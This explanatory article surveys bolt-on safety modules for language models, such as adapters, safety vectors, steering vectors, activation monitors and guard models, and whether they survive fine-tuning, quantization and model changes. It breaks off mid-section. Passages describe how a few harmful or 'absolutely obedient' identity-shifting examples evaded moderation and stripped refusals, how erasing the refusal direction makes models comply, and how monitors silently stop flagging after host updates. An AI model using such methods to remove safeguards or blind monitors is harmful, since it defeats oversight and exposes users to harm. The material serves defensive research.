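# Do bolt-on safety modules survive base model updates and transfer across model families?

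## Safety modules and the models they attach to

A bolt-on safety module is a safety component built separately from a language model, called the host model, and then attached to it. Some modules are small files of extra weights that make the host refuse harmful requests. Others are small classifiers that use the numbers the host computes internally to flag possible problems. The approach is attractive because a team can build, test and replace the module without retraining the host, and because one module might in principle work with many hosts.

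However, operators compress hosts to save memory, fine-tune them (train them further on new data), and eventually replace them with a newer version or a competitor's model. Whether a module still works afterwards depends on which part of the host it attaches to and how the change affected that part.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are numbers set during training and arranged in matrices, or rectangular grids, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each prompt by running the text through those matrices. The matrices are grouped into layers that run in sequence, and a model with the Llama-7B architecture has 32 layers.

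The residual stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and passes from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the list, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the list is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers have added. The length of the list is the model's width. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) gives widths from 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

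A coordinate is one position in the list, and in theory it has no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, gives a model that behaves exactly as before. Suppose a model's stream is only two numbers wide, and the first number rises on harmful requests. A quarter turn gives an equally good model in which the second number rises instead. A classifier that reads the first number works perfectly on the original and is useless on the rotated copy, although the two models answer every prompt alike. Similarly, shuffling the order of a layer's hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, a fact that Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

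Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that real models depart somewhat from the theory by favouring some coordinates over others. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. This is little help in moving a module between models, because two separate training runs need not put the same information in the same coordinate.

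Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under standard technical conditions, if two models of equal width give identical output scores, an invertible affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. A simple classifier built on the first model's final-layer activations therefore has an exact counterpart on the second, with different parameters. Rival companies' models do not give identical outputs, so the counterpart is approximate at best, and somebody still has to find the map.

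### Four kinds of module

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. The layer then computes with

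W + BA

in place of W, usually with a constant in front of BA to set its strength. Training starts with B at zero, so at first the adapter does nothing. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W holds 16,777,216 weights, while at rank 8 the adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can add BA into W for good, which makes the adapted model run as fast as the plain one, and can subtract it later to swap in another adapter.

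Only the training data, such as examples of harmful requests and good refusals, makes a LoRA adapter a safety module. But the adapter's weights are specific to its host model. Matrix A picks out certain directions in the incoming activations, matrix B adds certain directions to the outgoing ones, and both were trained to correct the output of one particular weight matrix, W.

A safety vector is a difference between two whole sets of weights. It belongs to a wider class, task vectors: the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes the common recipe for the safety version. Researchers take an aligned model (one that has had safety training), fine-tune a copy of it on harmful data, and subtract the harmful copy from the aligned original. Another recipe subtracts a checkpoint saved before the safety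 training, which developers often do not release. To repair some other model, one adds the difference to its weights:

repaired weights = current weights + s × (aligned weights − less safe weights)

where s sets the strength. Unlike a LoRA adapter, a full safety vector has as many numbers as the model itself. The addition goes position by position, so it makes sense only if a weight in one model does the same job as the weight at that position in the other.

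Steering vectors change a model's activations without changing its weights. During inference, the operator adds a fixed direction r, scaled by s, to the residual stream, so an activation h becomes h + s × r. The best-known example is the refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding this vector made models refuse harmless instructions, and erasing the direction from the activations made chat models comply with harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven sets of refusals. It finds that the directions are geometrically distinct, but that steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

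The last kind, the activation monitor, changes nothing in the host. It is a small classifier, also called a probe, that reads activations and flags prompts or answers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses the simplest form, which takes the activation h at the last token of the prompt in one chosen layer, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, adds the results up and turns the sum into a probability:

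score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one number per coordinate, b is a single constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A probe on a host 4,096 wide therefore has 4,097 parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes the appeal of probes to how little computation they add, since they reuse features the host has already computed instead of running the output through a second language model. A monitor cannot damage the host's answers, but for the same reason its failures are easy to overlook. If w no longer lines up with the signal, the host's answers stay the same while the monitor stops raising alarms or raises them for the wrong prompts.

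### Guard models, and adapters that read the host

A text-level guard model is an alternative to all four. It is a separate language model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that receives the prompt or the answer as text and labels it safe or unsafe. It neither reads nor changes the host's weights or activations, so it can be used with any model. Bakker and Louizos used one copy of Llama-Guard-3-8B to label answers from six models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, without adjusting for differences in width or coordinates. Duan writes that guards are easier to reuse across models, while monitors depend on the internal geometry of one checkpoint (one saved set of weights) but can read what the host has computed before it outputs any text.

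If guards transfer so easily between models, the main reason to use anything else is to save computation. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a guard as large as its host model as 100% extra computation. Smaller guards need less computation but perform worse, especially on hard tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the host, a guard with 25 million weights scored 0.61 at detecting invented content in summaries, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A guard the same size as the host scored 0.88.

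Their Disentangled Safety Adapter also reached 0.88, with less than 1% extra computation. In its strongest form, the adapter is a scaled-down copy of the host model that runs alongside it and receives activations from every host layer. Because the adapter uses the host's representations of the text, it only has to learn what is unsafe about it. The adapter sends nothing back into the host's layers, whereas LoRA alters all the intermediate activations and therefore the input to any monitor on the same host.

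The same design can influence the answers. In this version the adapter produces its own scores for the next token, and the system mixes them with the host's:

final scores = λ × host's scores + (1 − λ) × adapter's scores

When λ is 1, the output comes from the host model alone. Krishna and colleagues used a safety classifier, itself a reading adapter, to lower λ only for prompts it flagged. They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests on which lower scores are safer, the unmodified model scored 0.58. A LoRA adapter trained for safety reduced this to 0.04 but also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 7.07 to 6.37. With the classifier controlling λ, the mixing adapter also scored 0.04 on StrongREJECT, and its MT-Bench score was 6.89.

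These modules are convenient because they read the host's activations, but this also makes them dependent on the host. Krishna and colleagues evaluated their classifiers "across multiple model families", using two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B. They trained a separate adapter for each model and never moved one to another host. The refusal-direction work likewise extracted a new vector from every model. Claims of testing across model families are common in this literature, and they usually mean that a separate module was built for each family. Such tests are good evidence that the method generalizes, but they don't show what happens to a finished module when its host changes.

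### What can happen to the host

The changes below differ in whether they preserve the base model's tensor shapes and the coordinates of its internal representations. A module's numbers fit into the new model only if the shapes match, and they may be meaningless there if the coordinates have changed.

| Change to the host | Matrix shapes | Meaning of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to fewer bits (quantization) | Same | Nearly the same, unless the method rotates the activations |
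| Fine-tuning | Same | Related, with some drift |
| New version trained on from the old one | Usually the same | Related, with more room for drift |
| New version trained from scratch | Sometimes the same | No reason to match |
| Another size in the same family | Usually different | Usually no reason to match |
| Another family | Usually different; widths can coincide | No reason to match |

Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. Most methods only round the numbers, but *SpinQuant* (2024) first rotates the residual stream to remove extreme values that round badly. At full precision, the rotated network computes the same function as the original, so this is the toy example's quarter turn applied to a real model. A monitor or steering vector from the original model would have the right dimensions for the quantized one but point in the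 wrong direction, unless the operator rotated it too.

The evidence on fine-tuning and continued training comes from work on detecting copied models. Zhu and colleagues paired each hidden unit of one model with the most similar unit of another and checked whether the pairs were in order, unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. They compared Llama 2 7B with Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it through 750 billion tokens of further training, and the probability of the match arising by chance was too small for the computer to represent. The match between Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B was no better than chance, although they are successive versions with the same architecture. The match between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B was also no better than chance.

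The relevant grouping is lineage, meaning all the models fine-tuned from one released checkpoint, whose weights correspond one to one. A module may still fail on some models within its lineage, because the test can detect a correspondence that is far too loose for a delicate classifier. Models from different lineages have no position-by-position correspondence for a module to rely on.

Names are a poor guide to whether two models have related weights. The same tests showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models for Southeast Asian languages that were made by further training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. Neighbouring versions of a model may or may not have related weights. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) moved weight differences between Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1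 8B with good results, which suggests that the weights of those two are related.

Models of different sizes normally have different widths, so a vector or adapter made for one does not fit the other. Some small models are cut from larger ones, however. Zhu and colleagues could trace each layer of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so these models are partly related despite their different shapes. Other models share a width despite differing in size, such as Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports safety gains after exchanging safety vectors between these two, which is a reason to treat the right-hand column of the table as an expectation rather than a rule.

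Matching widths don't guarantee that a steering vector will transfer between model families. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, so a vector from one can be added to the other without an error message. If the two coordinate systems are unrelated, the vector is effectively a random direction in the second model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so the vector would have only a tiny component along whatever direction the second model uses for refusal.

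### Loading, having an effect, and being safe

Saying that a safety module "transfers" can mean that it loads on the new model, that it still changes the model's behaviour, or that the resulting system is as safe as before. Only the last matters to a user, and it is the hardest to show.

A safety module can load into a host model if their tensor shapes match. A change in the host's behaviour is stronger evidence that the module works there, but still weak, because almost any large enough disturbance of a network changes its output. The change can even look like improved safety. An early version of the mixing adapter produced poor text, and Krishna and colleagues note that this contributed to its low StrongREJECT score, since the benchmark gives low scores to unhelpful answers as well as refusals. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with a score for ordinary usefulness, so that readers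 can distinguish a model that refuses from one that produces gibberish.

Checking whether a system is as safe as before fine-tuning requires comparing it with the original host and module together. Fine-tuning can weaken the host's own safety training, so the system can become less safe even if the module still works. Suppose a host with its module complies with 5% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, it complies with 40% without the module and 20% with it. The module halves the compliance rate, but the system is four times as likely to comply as it was before fine-tuning. A paper that reports only the 40% and 20% figures shows that the module has an effect, but not that safety survived. When researchers move an adapter to a new host, a useful measure is recovered lift, the share of a freshly trained adapter's gain that the moved adapter achieves.

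### How researchers measure safety

For modules that change behaviour, the main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. The same host can score very differently on plain requests and on requests that an attacker has disguised to get past the model's training. A person or, more often, another language model judges whether the host complied.

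A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. The most informative tests of over-refusal are harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. XSTest contains both such prompts and unsafe ones.

Monitors need other measures because they output scores, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, doesn't depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The figures of 0.61 and 0.88 for the guards above are AUROCs.

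The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, depends on the threshold. Even a low rate matters at scale. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. Duan therefore reports both AUROC and the share of harmful prompts a monitor catches when the threshold is set for a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%. An update can change the false-positive rate without changing AUROC. If the new host raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a threshold left at its old value flags many more harmless prompts.

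## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens built-in safety

Before release, developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning then changes the weights that produce those refusals, and the new training data rarely includes refusals that would preserve the behavior. A safety module therefore often has to work on a model that has lost some of its built-in safety.

### The 2023 experiments

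Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning weakened the safety of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They sent each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

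| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Each harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of them cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After fine-tuning, the two models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that the examples did not cover.

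A company that offers fine-tuning can screen uploaded data for harmful content, so Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained none. In each, the model adopts the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and announces its obedience before carrying out a harmless request. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged this data. The test prompts addressed the model by its new identity, but that alone doesn't explain the rise in harmful responses, because the original models had a harmfulness rate of 0% on the same prompts.

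Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers, come closest to what a well-meaning user might upload. One epoch (one pass through the data) was enough to cause the damage in the table. On Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Adding 500 examples of refusals to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

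### Unstable measurements

Later work has made these results harder to generalize, partly because the measurements are unstable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control the randomness in training, and tested 150 checkpoints on the 440 harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama runs that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the prompts. Some of that gap comes from randomness in how a model samples its answers, since the same checkpoint also scored differently from test to test.

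Every fine-tuned version of the two models complied more often than the model it came from. This is weaker evidence of lost safety training than it seems, because the original models may have had little to lose. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to Meta's and Mistral's versions without instruction tuning. The variation between seeds is informative whichever versions they tested.

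They also trained Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, and harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. This suggests that the damage depends more on how much the data differs from what the model already writes than on the mechanics of training. GPT-4o-mini became safer when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning itself.

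In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning instruction-tuned models sometimes raised the rate of harmful answers and sometimes lowered it. They gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts, labelled the answers with Llama Guard 3, and reported results for the checkpoint that performed best on each fine-tuning task. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the prompts before fine-tuning, 6.9% after training on school mathematics and 3.6% after training on science questions. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after mathematics training.

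Training Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions appeared to raise its rate of unsafe responses to 48.7%, but much of this increase probably comes from errors by the judge, Llama Guard. Checkpoints trained on these questions tended to answer everything, including requests for dangerous information, with a single character, and Llama Guard labelled many of those characters unsafe.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails. A change of a few points on one benchmark after a single training run is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning made a model less safe or that a module restored its safety.

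### An audit of public fine-tunes

All these researchers did their own fine-tuning. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead audited models that other people had published, as a first step towards testing a patch for them.

Han and Takahashi started with a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and looked for the recent models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with the most derivatives. The top four had 2,688 derivatives between them. They narrowed these to 1,298 with a keyword search of the models' descriptions, then used a language model to check whether each description documented the task, the training method, the data and any safety measures. They picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models and kept eight checkpoints to compare with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned release, and four to compare with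 Qwen3-1.7B.

The set includes models for programming, cybersecurity and function calling (operating other software), and one whose maker deliberately removed its refusals. The set is not a random sample, so its averages don't estimate the damage in a typical public fine-tune.

The audit scores each model on four axes. Safety covers harmful requests and attempts to trick the model, and Cyber covers help with hacking. Excess covers harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. General covers knowledge and reasoning. The axes use 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, about 40% of which count towards the scores below. Higher is better on every axis, so a low Excess score means the model refuses many harmless requests.

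| Axis | Llama, original | Llama, mean of 8 | Qwen, original | Qwen, mean of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Cyber | 61.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Excess | 27.4 | 30.0 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| General | 16.9 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 |

On Llama, mean Safety fell by 4.9 points across eight checkpoints. However, one of these is the pre-instruct model from which Meta made the reference instruct model, so it is not a fine-tune of the reference. Its Safety score was 17.5 points lower than the reference model's, and without it the mean loss is about 3.1 points.

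Even that figure may be too high. Aegis-SFT-DPO lost 14.2 points, although its maker trained it on a content-safety dataset. Han and Takahashi compared one weight matrix across all the checkpoints. In Aegis-SFT-DPO, this matrix differs from the instruct model's by 18.3%, and the pre-instruct model's matrix differs by the same amount. So does that of a programming model called code-instruct, while the other five differ by less than 4%. This suggests that the makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct started from the pre-instruct version, in which case neither model had the instruct version's safety training. The remaining five lost 0.9 points on average, and one, Vikhr-Instruct, gained 6.2.

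Mean Safety on Qwen rose slightly, but individual models' scores changed substantially. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a function-calling model, gained 18.5. All four Qwen fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than the original, and the mean Excess score fell by 20.1 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's Excess score fell the most, by 29.7 points, so its Safety gain probably reflects a general tendency to refuse requests.

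Han and Takahashi also audited four derivatives of each of two larger models. Mean Safety rose by 1.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.3 on Qwen3.5-27B.

These scores are rough. Every model received the same instructions to be helpful and refuse unsafe requests, which may differ from the instructions its maker intended. Three language models labelled each answer by majority vote, and in a check on about 276,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22.4%. The General scores of the small models are especially doubtful, since the original Llama scored only 16.9 out of 100. The large differences between checkpoints are more convincing than the small average changes.

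### Safety training in the first words

Models usually refuse in the first few words of an answer. If safety training mainly makes a model more likely to begin with something like "I can't", fine-tuning only has to change those words to weaken it, and the rest of the answer may follow from what the model learned earlier. Han and Takahashi trace this explanation to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2025 paper with the same lead author as the 2023 experiments.

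The 2023 results fit it well. The identity-shifting data taught the models to open their replies obediently and contained no harmful content, yet training on it removed most of their refusals. Five weight updates on the ten harmful examples raised Llama's harmfulness rate to 50%. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. However, their identity-shifting examples changed both the model's supposed identity and its opening words, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

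The multiple-choice models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained show a limit to the explanation. Those models almost never opened with the usual refusal, but they answered with a single character instead and gave no dangerous information. A model becomes harmful only if it loses the refusal and can still write a useful answer. The explanation also doesn't account for why safety in their experiments generally worsened during the first two epochs and then improved. They say the cause of this recovery is unclear.

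### Similarity between safety data and task data

Another explanation is that fine-tuning weakens safety more when the new data resembles the safety training data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat models from Llama 2 7B and 13B, using 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers as the safety data.

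For each later fine-tuning task, they selected 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, choosing those most similar to the task data, those least similar, or a random sample. They measured similarity by the cosine between final-layer activations in a model without safety training. After training models on these selections, they fine-tuned them on two small datasets designed to damage safety and two ordinary ones, Alpaca and SAMSum (chat conversations with summaries).

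The models with dissimilar safety data ended up safer than those with similar data in 15 of 16 comparisons. The largest gap on ordinary data was 10.33 percentage points, between 13B models built with 5,000 safety examples and then trained to summarize SAMSum conversations. The rate of harmful answers was 80.33% with similar safety data and 70.00% with dissimilar data.

Part of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the 13B models with similar safety data gave harmful answers to 16.67% of prompts on average, against 10.33% for those with dissimilar data. The 7B models are a cleaner test because they started almost level, at 7.00% and 6.67%. After training on Alpaca, the rates were 44.67% and 39.67%, a difference of five points. Fraser and colleagues found a larger difference between two seeds, although on another model and benchmark.

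The random selections also fit poorly, because they should fall between the other two. With 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the task, the 7B model was least safe with random data. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. Using all 7,774 examples reduced the 7B model's rate after Alpaca to 32.33%, lower than with any of the selections. Similarity probably has some effect, but it is too small to explain why one public fine-tune loses 13 points and another gains 18.

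### Drift of the refusal direction

Fine-tuning may also weaken safety by shifting the model's refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this direction in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models during ten epochs of training on reasoning problems and general conversation. They recalculated it at successive checkpoints and measured its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means no change and 0 means perpendicular. The direction drifted in all three models, mostly early in training, with much of the movement in the first epoch. The drift increased with layer depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

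To test whether this drift causes the loss of safety, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + α × change along the original refusal direction

The last term measures how far each training example's activations have moved along the original direction since training began, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the paper reports less drift and fewer harmful answers without a loss in task performance. Values of 1 or 2 improved safety further, but the models learned the task less well.

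This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the activations and safety improved. It still doesn't isolate drift as the cause, because the penalty restrains the activations in every layer and at every token of the answer, and may also preserve safety by limiting other changes to the model.

Han and Takahashi audited models from many makers. The cosine between the instruct model's refusal direction and the checkpoint's own ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama checkpoints and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the Qwen fine-tunes. Across all 20 small and large checkpoints, the cosine was only weakly related to the average loss over the four axes, with rank correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. Sushi-Coder, for example, had a cosine of 0.97 but one of the largest overall losses.

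However, the four-axis average is a demanding test for a theory about refusal because it includes reasoning and over-refusal. Ranking the eight Llama checkpoints by Safety loss alone gives a correlation of about −0.8 with the cosine, so the models whose direction moved most tended to lose the most safety. Without the pre-instruct model and the two checkpoints that resemble it, the correlation weakens to about −0.6. Across the four Qwen fine-tunes, the correlation reverses to about +0.8, and the model that drifted most, Qwen3-1.7B-FC, began refusing far more requests of all kinds. These samples are very small, but they suggest that drift accompanies a change in refusal behaviour and does not indicate whether the model will refuse more or less.

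The cosine also depends on how researchers measure it. Han and Takahashi found that choosing another layer or averaging over different tokens could shift it by about 0.5 for several checkpoints. One Qwen3.5-27B derivative had a cosine of 1.00 because its maker had changed only layers 48 to 63, while the audit measured the direction at layer 28.

Fine-tuning did not appear to target the refusal direction specifically. In the small models, the weight changes aligned with it about as closely as with a random direction, so the drift is more likely a side effect of learning the new task.

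### What the module has to cope with

Fine-tuning changes the model that a safety module's developers tested, and they can't assume in advance by how much. If a steering vector is made from the instruct model's refusal direction, 98% of its magnitude lies along Vikhr-Instruct's own refusal direction, but 18% lies along Aegis-SFT-DPO's (cosines of 0.98 and 0.18), although both models share an architecture and lineage. An activation monitor that reads the original direction faces a similar problem.

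Hosts also differ in how much help they need. Sushi-Coder has lost much of its safety and could benefit from a module that makes it refuse more often. The same module could make Qwen3-1.7B-FC less useful, since that model already refuses most of the harmless requests in the audit. Han and Takahashi found that safety notes were a poor guide to how checkpoints behaved, so an operator has to test each host separately.

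## Adding a safety vector back to a fine-tuned model

If fine-tuning made a model less safe by changing its weights, an operator can try to repair the model by changing them again. It is hard to restore the safety training without erasing what the model learned from the new data.

### Subtract, scale, add

The technique comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a 2022 paper by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues. Adding a task vector to a related model tends to make it better at the task, and subtracting the vector tends to make it worse.

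Suppose a model has only two weights, and in the aligned version they are (1.0, 2.0). Researchers train a copy on harmful answers, which changes the weights to (1.0, 1.2). The safety vector is the aligned weights minus the harmful ones, or (0, 0.8). Meanwhile, a hospital fine-tunes the aligned model on medical questions and ends up with (1.5, 1.6). Adding half of the safety vector gives

(1.5, 1.6) + 0.5 × (0, 0.8) = (1.5, 2.0)

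The second weight is back at its original value, and the first keeps the change from medical training. The two copies come from the same base model, so their weights correspond, but they would not correspond to those of a separately trained model.

The repair also relies on the assumption that lowering the second weight by 0.4 during fine-tuning only damaged safety. The arithmetic doesn't show whether this is true. If the medical task needed the lower value, the repair has erased part of what the model learned.

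### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, turned this arithmetic into a repair method called RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic). They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat and made a less safe copy to subtract from it. Subtracting the version from before alignment training would have captured everything that training changed, including helpfulness.

The researchers first fine-tuned the host model on English Alpaca, then asked it the 550 harmful questions in CATQA, a dataset they built. They picked 100 of the questions it answered unsafely and trained the original chat model on those questions and answers. They then subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones to get the safety vector.

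RESTA assumes that ordinary fine-tuning does two things at once:

fine-tuned weights = original weights + task shift − λ × safety vector

Here λ is the unknown amount of safety lost. Adding the safety vector with strength γ leaves

original weights + task shift − (λ − γ) × safety vector

If γ equals λ, the loss cancels exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for every model instead of estimating each model's λ. If a model's λ is below 0.5, the repair adds back more than was lost, which could make the model refuse harmless requests. The equation also assumes that safety is lost in the same direction whether the new data teaches Hindi or programming.

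An optional step before the addition, DARE (Drop and Rescale), is meant to leave fewer fine-tuning changes that oppose the safety vector. It sets a random share p of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). These experiments set p to 0.3, which discards 30% of the changes and enlarges the others by 43%, keeping the expected total the same. Yu and colleagues, who introduced DARE in 2023, found that models could lose over 90% of their fine-tuning changes and still perform competitively.

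Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the host on five tasks, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. The tasks were Chinese, Hindi and English versions of Alpaca, code, and school mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful questions. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers over the five tasks, without DARE.

| Benchmark | Original model | After LoRA | LoRA, repaired | After full fine-tuning | Full, repaired |
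|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 16.5 | 3.6 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.8 |

For full fine-tuning on the last two benchmarks, these averages come from the paper's individual task scores, which don't match its printed averages. The paper's headline result for LoRA, a drop from 18.6% to 5.1%, excludes CATQA and uses DARE. Without DARE, the drop would be to 6.2%. DARE gave no consistent benefit after full fine-tuning.

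The CATQA results are partly circular because 100 of the benchmark's questions were used to build the safety vector. HarmfulQA is a better test because it covers different topics, and there the repair removed most of the damage. The repair was less complete in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, the LoRA models gave unsafe answers to 53.6% of questions before the repair and 27.4% after it, compared with 10.2% for the original chat model.

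Task scores fell only slightly. The LoRA model for code, for example, went from 15.9% to 14.6% on a programming test. But the tasks were multiple-choice questions, language inference, code and mathematics, so the scores did not measure whether the repaired models refused harmless requests more often.

### Losing the task along with the damage

Researchers who developed later repair methods used RESTA as a baseline and found much larger losses in task accuracy. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.0%. Applying RESTA lowered accuracy to 56.3%, removing almost the whole gain, and reduced harmful answers on the DirectHarm benchmark only from 22.1% to 18.3%. Developers of a rival method have less reason to tune a baseline carefully, but two other teams also report large losses. Their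 remedies all limit what the repair adds to the model.

SafeMERGE changes only some layers. Its inputs are two LoRA adapters for the same host, one trained on the task and one trained on harmful prompts with safe answers. For each layer, Djuhera and colleagues also subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's, which gives a matrix V of the changes that alignment made. They then measure how far the task adapter's change, ΔW, agrees with its projection onto the directions in V:

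ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

They replace the layer's change with a weighted average of the two adapters' changes only if ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8. After this repair, the Qwen2.5 mathematics model had 78.4% accuracy, and its rate of harmful answers fell to 10.1%, below the original model's 14.2%.

A low ρ means that a change points away from the directions alignment used, but such a change isn't necessarily harmful. Still, choosing layers by this cosine measure worked better than choosing those that had moved furthest. On a Llama-3.1-8B mathematics model, choosing by distance cut accuracy from 78.2% to 42.1% and left 17.4% of answers harmful. Choosing by cosine gave 78.5% accuracy and 8.8% harmful answers.

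Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, instead remove part of the safety vector. They run 128 harmful prompts, paired with refusals, through the aligned model and record the output of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition sorts the directions in these outputs by how much of the variation they account for. Zhou and colleagues keep the leading directions and discard whatever part of the safety vector lies outside them:

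repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × P × safety vector

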